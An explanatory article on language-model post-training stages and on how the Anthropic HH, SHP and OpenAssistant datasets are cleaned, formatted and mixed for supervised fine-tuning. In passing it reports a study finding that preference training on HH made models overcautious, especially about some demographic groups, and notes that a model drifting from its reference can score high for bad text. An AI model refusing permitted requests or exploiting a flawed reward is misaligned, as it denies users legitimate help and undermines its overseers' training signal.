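# Supervised fine-tuning on mixed dialogue data before preference optimisation, and how far it limits later alignment

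## The stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT starts out as a program that predicts text. Its developers pretrain a neural network on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, a language model that hasn't been trained as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train this model to imitate good answers. They usually follow this with preference optimisation, which trains the model on judgements about which answers are better. The good answers for SFT often come from a mixture, a training set that draws on several datasets in chosen proportions. For example, researchers have combined Anthropic HH, SHP and OpenAssistant, three public collections of dialogue and replies.

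Preference optimisation starts from the model that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces. If the supervised data were poor or narrow, later training might never make up for it, and SFT would then put a ceiling on the finished assistant. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "ceiling" means, and the meanings are easier to tell apart once the stages are clear.

### What a base model does with a question

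A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. To produce text, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

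Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the response in order. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

This procedure does not mark the prompt as a request. A question on a web page may be part of a list of questions, so another question is a likely continuation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Lambert also gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1,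 gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

Both models had learned the fact, but only one gave it as an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly says that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. That reasoning is weaker for more recent models. Lambert estimates that training after pretraining took about 5% of the compute for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, and he expects the "unlocking" view to hold mainly for light training recipes, not the heaviest ones.

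### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT raises the probability of given responses to given prompts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write its loss, the number that training tries to make small, as the negative log-probability of the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

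The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each example response given its prompt, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm turns it into a sum with one term per token. Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole response then has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of about 1.02, of which the first token contributes 0.69. Training changes the parameters most for the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

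Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but the data and the tokens that count towards the loss are different. Developers put every conversation into a chat template, a fixed format with special markers that show whether the system, the user or the assistant is speaking. When the model is used, the software ends the prompt with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and after enough training the likely continuation is an answer. Developers usually leave the user's words out of the loss so that the model learns to respond rather than to predict what users ask. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, 27 billion tokens, about 61% of the total, counted towards the loss after this masking.

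SFT has two weaknesses that matter for all the later stages. First, the model trains on text it didn't write, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Jiang and colleagues compare this to behaviour cloning in reinforcement learning, where a model imitates an expert's actions and small errors compound for the same reason. Second, SFT treats every example in the dataset as good and has no direct way to mark a response as one to avoid. In *Q&A 3*, an instalment of his course, Lambert calls this a huge difference from reinforcement learning.

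### Preference pairs and the reward model

Comparisons between responses can supply the missing negative signal, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an expert one. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ ($w$ for win) and a rejected response $y_l$ ($l$ for lose).

To learn from such pairs, one needs an assumption about where the choices come from. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as follows:

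$$P(\text{first preferred to second})=\sigma\big(r^*_1-r^*_2\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^*_1-r^*_2)}}$$

Each response has a hidden score $r^*$. The probability that a person prefers the first of two responses depends only on the difference between their scores, which the logistic function $\sigma$ converts into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%. The model allows for disagreement between people, but it assumes that a single number can measure how good a response is.

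Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$ to stand in for them. They usually start from the supervised model and add a layer that outputs one number per response. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

which is again a negative log-probability, this time of the choice that the human made. It falls as the reward model puts the chosen response further above the rejected one.

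### RLHF and its KL penalty

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so as to produce the well-rewarded kind more often. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the reward from the reward model:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,]}_{\text{average reward}}\;-\;\beta\;\underbrace{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,]}_{\text{departure from the reference model}}$$

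The left-hand term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The right-hand term penalises the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually a frozen copy of the supervised model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

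For a single response, the penalty subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward. If β is 0.1 and the model is ten times as likely as the reference model to give a response, the reward for that response falls by about 0.23 points. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on, so a model whose responses are very different can get high scores for bad text. Second, without the penalty the model may end up giving only a few high-scoring answers.

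### Training on preferences without a reward model

RLHF is laborious. It involves several models at once and a constant supply of fresh samples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids most of this. The RLHF objective has an exact solution in terms of the reference model, and Rafailov and colleagues used it to rewrite the reward as a ratio of the model's own probabilities. Put into the Bradley-Terry model, the ratio gives a loss that needs only preference pairs:

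$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w-g_l)\big)\big],\qquad g_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

The quantity $g$ is computed once for the chosen response ($g_w$) and once for the rejected one ($g_l$). The fraction inside it measures how much more likely the response is under the model in training than under the reference model. The loss falls when the chosen response has gained more, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has the same loss of about 0.69. Each update then pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.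 The loss depends only on the gap between $g_w$ and $g_l$, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the probability of the rejected one drops faster.

The comparison needs a sensible reference model. When the supervised model that generated the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a substitute on the chosen responses, which is itself a round of SFT.

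*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response rather than preference pairs. Its loss draws on Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses RLVR instead of RLHF because all its prompts allowed such a check, which avoided the need for a reward model and the noise it would introduce.

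### Where the standard order came from

The sequence of SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning became standard with InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3. Ziegler, Stiennon and their co-authors had used the method in work from 2019 and 2020 to summarise text and to continue it in a given style. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) adopted it from them and applied it to a wide range of instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

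About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, agreeing with one another about 73% of the time. The team trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, the team ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts, using the PPO algorithm and a KL penalty that kept the model close to its supervised version.

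Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. They preferred them to those of GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt 71% of the time, so good prompting closes only part of the gap. The supervised model ranked between prompted GPT-3 and the final model. The choice of supervised data also mattered. Versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on about a million examples from FLAN or T0, two collections of academic language tasks, did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the supervised model, which was trained on demonstrations for 13,000 prompts.

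In this recipe, the supervised model was the starting point for reinforcement learning, the reference for the KL penalty and the network from which the reward model was built. Supervised models also produced most of the responses that the contractors compared. A flaw in SFT could therefore affect the final model in several ways.

### The order in 2026

In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace how recipes have since become longer and more varied. By 2024, open recipes had settled on SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Tülu 3 is the standard example, with about a million supervised examples, about a million preference pairs and only about ten thousand prompts for RLVR. In 2025, DeepSeek R1 made reinforcement learning the central stage. Its developers began with SFT on over 100,000 reasoning samples, ran RLVR at large scale, and then returned to SFT with about 800,000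 samples, many of them filtered from the output of the reinforcement-learning run. They finished with more reinforcement learning on a mix of verifiable and preference rewards.

Several of the 2026 recipes train specialist models and combine them. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash first goes through general SFT. Its developers then train about six specialists, each with further SFT and reinforcement learning, and merge their skills into one student by on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student trains on responses it has generated itself. For each response, training shifts the student's token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra use the same approach with more than ten specialists.

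SFT still comes first in most of these recipes. One exception is Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which goes from a base model with extra "mid-training" straight to reinforcement learning, and uses SFT afterwards to combine the results. The difference is smaller than it looks, since Lambert finds mid-training and SFT almost indistinguishable in some respects. Both can introduce the reasoning habits that reinforcement learning then strengthens.

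The place of preference optimisation is less settled. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes four stages of reinforcement learning after SFT, with rewards for chat and style only in the last. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts distillation after SFT and then optimises human-preference and verifiable rewards together. Mellum 2 has no preference stage, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes skipping it as common for reasoning and agent work. Developers who use RLVR also often drop the KL penalty, because an automatic check is harder to exploit than a reward model. Later training then still starts from the supervised model, but no explicit penalty keeps it close to that model.

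### Four questions inside the word "ceiling"

*Rufus-Air* describes SFT as the floor on which reinforcement learning builds. In its account, SFT trains the model to answer in a format that a checker can read, gives it some competence across many subjects, and provides enough practice with long conversations that reinforcement learning can refine its behaviour instead of creating it from nothing. Calling SFT a ceiling is a stronger claim, and it can mean any of four things.

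To test whether a better supervised model gives a better final model, one can train on two different mixtures, apply the same preference optimisation to both, and check whether the model that leads after SFT still leads at the end. In a related experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on a combination of Anthropic HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. They found that up to 7 billion parameters, the alignment methods they compared added virtually nothing to SFT alone. This is limited evidence that SFT restricts later alignment, because their supervised examples were a subset of the chosen responses in the preference data, so the later stage introduced little new information. They expected larger gains from stronger base models or from supervised data less like the preference data.

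Preference training can raise the average quality of a model's responses without producing anything new. It is a separate question whether it can make a response common when the supervised model almost never gives it. Reinforcement learning rewards only what the model writes, so a response with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever be rewarded. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) accordingly class preference optimisation after SFT as a reweighting of behaviour already within reach, though they present this only as a tendency. DPO can at least train on a rare response, because people or other models may have written its preference pairs.

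A model can also improve on every benchmark and keep the manner it acquired in SFT. A single training run cannot show whether its values and habits persist too, such as the opinions it favours or the requests it refuses, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore compares five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. The stages before the last one normally used balanced data, so in most cases the model entered the final stage with no strong leaning.

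Zhao and colleagues warn that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that is too strong or too narrow can leave brittle patterns and less room for reinforcement learning to generalise. Some developers already train with this in mind. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports going through each supervised dataset only about once, partly to maintain entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities over different continuations. Ouyang and colleagues, however, went through their dataset 16 times and found that the extra passes improved human ratings. A model that gains less from later training can still finish ahead. Suppose a heavily supervised model goes from 60 points to 65 and a lightly supervised one goes from 50 to 62. The first gains less than half as much but still scores higher. If the second had reached 70, lighter SFT would have been the better choice.

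## What the HH, SHP and OpenAssistant datasets contain

Anthropic HH, SHP and OpenAssistant all record which of two or more replies people preferred. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy the preferred reply, even if people preferred it only because the alternatives were worse. What a model learns from these datasets therefore depends a lot on who wrote the replies and which replies they were compared with.

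For HH ("helpful and harmless"), paid workers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between the models' replies (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) is a collection of Reddit comments, and most of what follows about it comes from Stanford's dataset card. For OpenAssistant, volunteers wrote both sides of the conversation (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*).

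| | Anthropic HH | SHP | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | Paid crowdworkers | Reddit users | Volunteers |
| Who wrote the replies | Language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | Reddit users | Volunteers, with a small share from models |
| Who judged | The worker in the conversation | Reddit voters | Several volunteers per set of replies |
| Size | About 162,000 comparisons | 385,563 comparisons | 161,443 messages |
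| Turns | Usually several | One | One or several |
| Languages | English | English | 35 |
| Licence | MIT | None named; Reddit's terms apply | Apache 2.0 |

### Anthropic HH: two continuations of one dialogue

Anthropic recruited workers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork, two online platforms for freelance work. After every message, the worker saw two possible replies, picked one and continued the conversation from there. Each choice produced one comparison, which contains the dialogue so far and the two replies. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons.

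In the helpful part of HH, which makes up about 73% of the comparisons, workers asked for any help a model can give in text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red teaming) and picked the more *harmful* reply. In the released data, the less harmful reply is labelled as chosen.

Suppose a worker asks for help with a bank robbery, and one reply declines while the other asks which bank. The worker picks the second, more harmful reply. The refusal therefore enters the dataset as the chosen response, but the conversation continues as if the assistant had never refused. A few messages later, the shared dialogue may contain several bad answers. Training on every assistant turn teaches a model to give such answers, while training only on the final reply teaches it to recover from them. Bai and colleagues wanted to explore bad behaviour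 thoroughly, and they concede that the design is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. They advise others to have workers continue from the better reply.

The models that wrote the replies also changed during the project. The first batch has 44,000 helpful and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, with replies from a model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if its prompt contained examples of a good assistant. The second batch has 52,000 helpful comparisons but only 2,000 from red teaming. For this batch, the team usually generated 16 candidate replies and used an early reward model to select among them. The third batch has 22,000 comparisons from models that had been through RLHF, and none are from red teaming. Nearly all the replies to hostile prompts therefore come from the earliest model.

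The HH labels are noisy. At one point about 20 workers accounted for roughly 80% of the data, and Anthropic had selected its regular workers for the variety and sophistication of their dialogues, not for the accuracy of their choices. When its researchers judged about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the workers around 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If both groups made mistakes independently and equally often, each would be wrong on about a quarter of the pairs. Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set.

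Workers rarely checked facts and often preferred replies with broken web links. A reward model trained on their choices made three mistakes with high confidence on a separate test, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. The comparison behind the worst mistake wasn't entirely fair, because Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading answer and the reward model had trained only on text from models.

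#### How good the chosen replies are

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked the harmless part of HH by hand. They read a random tenth of its chosen conversations, about 4,200, and asked whether the preferred reply was acceptable in itself. The assistant declined or explained why the request was harmful in only 11.8% of cases. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense, repeating the question or asking for more information. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were preferred only because the other reply was worse.

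One preferred reply in the audit is only a placeholder, the words "one of the words from the list" in angle brackets. A model that imitates it learns to print placeholders, which is safe but not what people mean by a harmless assistant.

The audit may be somewhat too harsh. Some workers "red-teamed" with innocent questions, such as whether time only flows forward, and admitting ignorance or asking for clarification can be a reasonable reply to these. But even if half of the replies in the "failed" group were fine, about two thirds of the chosen replies would still be poor examples to copy. The figures cover only the harmless part, and the helpful part may well be much better.

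Chehbouni and colleagues also found that the two parts mention demographic groups at different rates. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, and "American" and "young" in the helpful part. In their experiments, preference training on HH could make models overcautious, and more so about some demographic groups than others.

#### Which parts of HH went into the combined mixture

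Developers don't have to use both parts of HH. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained its initial models on the helpfulness comparisons alone. It would be useful to know which parts Ethayarajh and colleagues used when they combined HH with SHP and OpenAssistant for the KTO paper.

For HH, Ethayarajh and colleagues cite a separate Anthropic paper on red teaming, by Ganguli and others (2022), rather than the paper by Bai and colleagues. Taken literally, this suggests that they used only red-teaming data. However, they describe HH as a set of preference pairs and judged their models on helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the ordinary HH comparisons seem more likely. The question remains open because they don't specify a subset in their description of the experiment, and there is none listed in the model card for Contextual AI's *archangel_kto_pythia1-4b*, one of the models from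 the project.

If the harmless part was included, its faults matter for KTO as well as for SFT. To get labels for KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues assumed that every chosen response was desirable and every rejected one undesirable, an assumption they describe as naive. Going by the audit, more than four in ten of the "desirable" responses from the harmless part would be harmful.

### SHP: Reddit comments and their votes

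SHP contains questions posted on Reddit and answers written by other users, with no assistant replies. Each example pairs two answers to the same question and records which got the higher score, which is one plus the answer's upvotes minus its downvotes. The posts come from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, on subjects that include law, physics and car repair. About a quarter of the comparisons come from two subreddits on cooking and baking.

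Stanford asks users of SHP to cite *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021). The paper proposes a way to measure how hard a dataset is for a particular kind of model, and is not about SHP itself.

Raw scores would be misleading, because a comment that appears early has more time to collect votes. Stanford therefore keeps a pair only when the later comment has the higher score. Say one comment appears at noon and ends up with a score of 5, and another appears at three o'clock and ends up with 20. The later comment won despite its late start, so it becomes the chosen response. With the scores the other way round, the noon comment might simply have had more readers, and Stanford leaves the pair out. (One line of the dataset card gives the order in reverse, but both its introduction and its description of the data require the later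 comment to win.)

This is a sensible way to infer a preference, but it's awkward for finding answers worth imitating. Under this rule, an earlier comment can't be preferred to a later one, so the first comment under a post can enter the dataset only as a rejected response, however good it is.

SHP also gives each pair a score ratio, the winner's score divided by the loser's. In the example above it is 4. Each comment needs a score of only 2, so a pair with scores of 3 and 2 can qualify on a difference of one vote. Stanford recommends using only pairs above some minimum ratio. On the cooking data, it trained a reward model on pairs with a ratio of at least 2 and used no more than five pairs from any post. Accuracy improved on test pairs with ratios below 3.5, even though the model was trained on less data. This suggests that many of the close pairs are mostly noise, although the limit on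 pairs per post may account for some of the gain.

Because one post can supply many pairs, the same comment can be both chosen and rejected. For example, if three comments appear one after another and end up with scores of 5, 20 and 50, the comment with 20 is chosen over the one with 5 and rejected in favour of the one with 50. If a developer fine-tunes on every chosen response, the model learns to copy a comment that is labelled the worse answer in another pair. The labels are correct, but they don't show whether a comment is good enough to imitate.

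Stanford's example for SHP comes from the cooking forum. Someone with ten pounds of raspberries is tired of using tweezers to break them down into individual seeds. One commenter suggests an enzyme that cooks use to separate citrus segments. Another explains that raspberry stains fade quickly and hopes that "she" gets plenty of photos of the ones on her dress. Stanford prints the two comments without their scores. A model that imitates the higher-scoring comment learns to offer a practical suggestion if the enzyme tip scored higher, or to be charming without answering the question if the remark about the dress did.

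Either could happen, since Reddit users don't vote on helpfulness alone. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) prompts a model to predict SHP votes and tells it that people also upvote comments for being interesting or entertaining. This is an assumption rather than a measurement, but a plausible one. Scores are also public, and Stanford warns of a "herding effect" in which a high score attracts further votes. A comment may therefore have four times the score of another because it happened to get early votes.

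Stanford lists other limits of SHP. The preferred comment isn't necessarily the more accurate one, and most comments cite no source. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. SHP also isn't meant for teaching a model to avoid harm, because it lacks the toxic material this would require. Stanford NLP's successor dataset, *SHP-2*, adds material from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and has more than a million examples.

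### OpenAssistant: ranked message trees

OpenAssistant comes closest to what SFT needs, because people wrote its replies as examples of how an assistant should behave. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed through a website that split the work into small tasks, such as writing an opening prompt, replying as the user, replying as the assistant, or ranking other people's replies. As a result, a single conversation can have a different author at every turn.

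The result is a set of trees, each with an opening prompt as its root. Each reply starts a branch, which can split again, and any path down from the root is a valid conversation. In an example on OpenAssistant's dataset card, the opening prompt asks why we can't divide by zero, and two replies explain why. Under one of them, the user complains that maths is confusing and brings up irrational numbers, which the assistant then explains. The card doesn't show which of the two replies ranked higher, but they seem similar in kind. A model imitating either would learn to explain an idea directly, and the longer branch would also teach it to follow a change of subject.

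Of the 66,497 conversation trees in OpenAssistant, 52,159 contain only an opening prompt. The project recommends training on a version with 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages. Across the full dataset, about 45% of messages are in English and 27% in Spanish. Köpf and colleagues attribute the large Spanish share to publicity from well-known figures in the Spanish machine-learning community.

#### From several rankings to one order

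Several volunteers rank each set of replies independently, and the project's published settings specify three rankings. The organisers then merge the rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting procedure. For each pair of replies, the procedure counts how many people preferred each one. It then accepts these preferences in order, starting with the strongest, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted.

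Suppose two volunteers rank three replies in the order A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three put C last and two put A above B, so the final order is A, B, C. If the rankings are instead A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three volunteers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so the procedure has to discard one of them to produce an order. Someone who sees only the final ranks can't tell that the volunteers disagreed.

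A top rank doesn't guarantee quality either. The OpenAssistant dataset card shows a message from a story set in 2035 that holds rank 0, the highest among its alternatives. Three reviewers gave it an average quality of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier OpenAssistant model wrote it, and it is one of 8,576 synthetic messages in the dataset. Developers can spot such cases in OpenAssistant because it has quality ratings as well as ranks. HH and SHP have no comparable rating of a reply on its own merits.

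#### What the volunteers were aiming for

OpenAssistant gave its volunteers detailed guidelines, whereas Anthropic largely let workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. Volunteers were told to write polite, concise assistant replies, to warn about risks in subjects such as medicine, and to present at least two common viewpoints when a user asked for an opinion. When ranking replies, they were to place an admission of ignorance below a correct answer but above a wrong one. The HH reward model got this ordering wrong in its three confident mistakes.

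The guidelines also barred prompts that the assistant could only refuse, so the dataset probably contains few clear refusals. A model trained on it alone would therefore get little practice in declining. HH has tens of thousands of hostile prompts, but good refusals are rare among its chosen replies too.

A small number of enthusiasts wrote a significant share of the OpenAssistant messages, so the dataset strongly reflects their interests and style. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. The organisers recruited respondents through the project's Discord server, so the survey may not represent all contributors. Some of the supposedly human text may have come from ChatGPT. The organisers banned people they caught pasting it in and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but they acknowledge that they can't have removed it all.

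The rankings have another weakness, which affects preference training more than SFT. OpenAssistant's volunteers mostly ranked replies written by other people, whereas OpenAI's contractors had mostly compared replies from supervised models, the kind of text that its reward model would have to score. When Köpf and colleagues used the OpenAssistant rankings for RLHF, the gains over SFT were inconsistent. With a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, language models rated the RLHF version's answers higher than the supervised version's (1068 against 979), but the RLHF version scored lower on a programming test (0.15 against 0.20). Köpf and colleagues suspect that the human-written comparisons are part of the reason, though they hadn't tested this. If they are right, SHP has the same problem, and so does HH for any developer whose model differs much from the ones that Anthropic was using in 2022.

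## How several dialogue sources become one supervised training set

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a list of prompts with one response each. HH has pairs of model replies, SHP has pairs of Reddit comments and OpenAssistant has trees of ranked messages, so none of them can be used unchanged. To combine them, developers have to choose which replies to keep, put everything into one format and decide how much of each source to use.

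Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the Archangel models for the KTO paper. They started from two families of base models: Pythia, with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and Meta's first Llama, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Ethayarajh announced 56 models, one for each combination of seven sizes and eight training methods, some of which skip SFT. All of them used HH, SHP and OpenAssistant, with the same batch size and optimiser, so differences between two models of the same size come from the training method. Archangel can't show how a different data mixture would have affected the results.

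Contextual AI's *Human-Aware Loss Functions (HALOs)*, the code behind Archangel, runs SFT with one command and KTO with another. Both commands list the same three datasets, and the KTO command loads the model that the SFT command saved.

### One format for every source

The three datasets store conversations differently. HH keeps a whole dialogue as one text with speaker labels, SHP has separate fields for a post and two comments, and OpenAssistant stores single messages, each with a link to the message it answers. HALOs has a loading function for each dataset, and every function receives the same four pieces of text to put before and after user and assistant turns, so all the conversations come out in the same layout.

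An SHP post becomes the user's turn, and the comment below it becomes the assistant's reply. For OpenAssistant, the loader follows a path down the conversation tree, alternating between user and assistant roles. In Contextual AI's example of a finished prompt, a user asks for a cake recipe, the assistant asks what kind of cake, and the user says chocolate. The prompt follows the usual chat template and ends with the marker that opens the assistant's next turn.

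Reformatting changes the layout of the text but not its wording. A Reddit comment that begins "as others have said" still begins that way after being labelled as an assistant turn, and a model that imitates it may refer to people who aren't in the conversation.

### Choosing the response to imitate

For HH, Ethayarajh and colleagues always used the chosen reply as the SFT target because the rejected one is often harmful, although an audit by Chehbouni and colleagues showed that many chosen replies in the harmless part are harmful too. For SHP and OpenAssistant, Ethayarajh and colleagues also used preferred replies, but not necessarily the most preferred one for each prompt. In the earlier example of three comments with scores of 5, 20 and 50, the target could be the one with 20. They call this setup more realistic, presumably because developers seldom have the best possible answer to every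 prompt. It also leaves preference training room to improve the model.

When a dataset scores responses individually, a developer can keep everything above a fixed score, keep everything above the average for its prompt, or sample responses with a probability that rises with the score. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest these rules for sorting responses into desirable and undesirable for KTO, but the rules would also work for SFT. OpenAssistant's quality ratings make the fixed cut-off easy to apply. Reviewers rated the top-ranked message from the story set in 2035 at about 0.42, so a minimum of 0.6 would remove it.

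Conditional SFT, another of the Archangel methods, also trains on rejected responses, which ordinary SFT has to discard. During training, a special token before each response marks it as good or bad. When people use the model, the software adds the "good" token to the prompt, which should make good responses more likely.

The choice of targets also changes the size of each source. With one target per prompt, a source has as many SFT examples as prompts, which can be far fewer than its pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues lost 72% of the data in an experiment on OpenAssistant when they kept a single response per prompt. This implies an average of about 3.6 responses, or 1.8 pairs, per prompt before the cut.

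### Filtering weak pairs and capping busy prompts

The exact filters used for Archangel remain unconfirmed. Neither the KTO paper nor the HALOs README gives a minimum score ratio for SHP or a limit on the number of pairs per prompt. The best evidence is Majkutewicz's *SHP-binarized*, a version of SHP that follows the HALOs procedure. It has 99,717 training pairs, 10,555 validation pairs and 10,454 test pairs, in total about 31% of the original 385,563. If this version is faithful, HALOs discards more than two thirds of SHP.

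The settings Stanford used for its own reward model (a ratio of at least 2, five pairs per post) would be a natural choice, but other filters could leave a similar number of pairs, so we can't tell from the count which filter was used.

A ratio filter has odd effects when used to find responses worth imitating. In the raspberry example, the data file gives the enzyme tip a score of 340 and the remark about the dress 166, a ratio of 2.05, so the pair would only just pass the cutoff of 2. A pair with scores of 4 and 2 would also pass, but a pair with scores of 500 and 300 would fail. This is sensible for a reward model, since voters were more evenly split over the pair with 500 and 300. For SFT, it could mean discarding an excellent answer because someone else also wrote a good one, while keeping an answer that hardly anyone voted for. A minimum score for the chosen response would be a better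 filter for SFT.

Even in preference training, stricter filtering doesn't always improve results. *COIG-P* (2025), which presents a large Chinese preference dataset, formed pairs from the available responses to 1,000 prompts and discarded those whose scores, assigned by language models, were too close. It then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining pairs and tested it on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark. Results generally improved as the minimum score difference rose to 2.0 points, then gradually got worse. A stricter filter removes noise, but it also removes difficult cases and leaves less data, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Kim, Seo and colleagues instead sampled 55,000 pairs from SHP evenly across score differences, to test their methods on narrow margins as well as wide ones.

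Capping the number of pairs per post limits repetition when a prompt has many answers. A post with 20 comments can supply up to 190 pairs, and the same comment may be preferred in as many as 19 of them. A developer who turned every pair into an SFT example would train on that comment 19 times, or at most five times with a cap of five pairs per post. If the developer keeps only one target per prompt, the cap is unnecessary for SFT but still needed for preference training.

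### Loss, shuffling and test prompts

Once the examples are ready, the software selects the tokens that count towards the loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each example into an input, which includes any earlier turns, and a target response. In the cake conversation, the assistant's question about what kind of cake would be context, and only its final reply would be a target. Some training libraries let developers change this. PyTorch's *hh rlhf helpful*, a loader for the helpful part of HH, has a setting that also counts the input towards the loss.

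Developers then shuffle the examples. If the model saw all of HH, then all of SHP and then all of OpenAssistant, the last source would influence the model's style more than its size warrants. Shuffling also mixes several sources into most training steps. If OpenAssistant makes up 6.5% of the data, a batch of 32 examples contains two from OpenAssistant on average, although about one batch in nine contains none.

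Test prompts have to stay out of the training set. Every HALOs loader can return either the training or the test part of a dataset, and the README describes a typical evaluation in which the trained model generates 512 responses and GPT-4 compares them with the responses that people chose.

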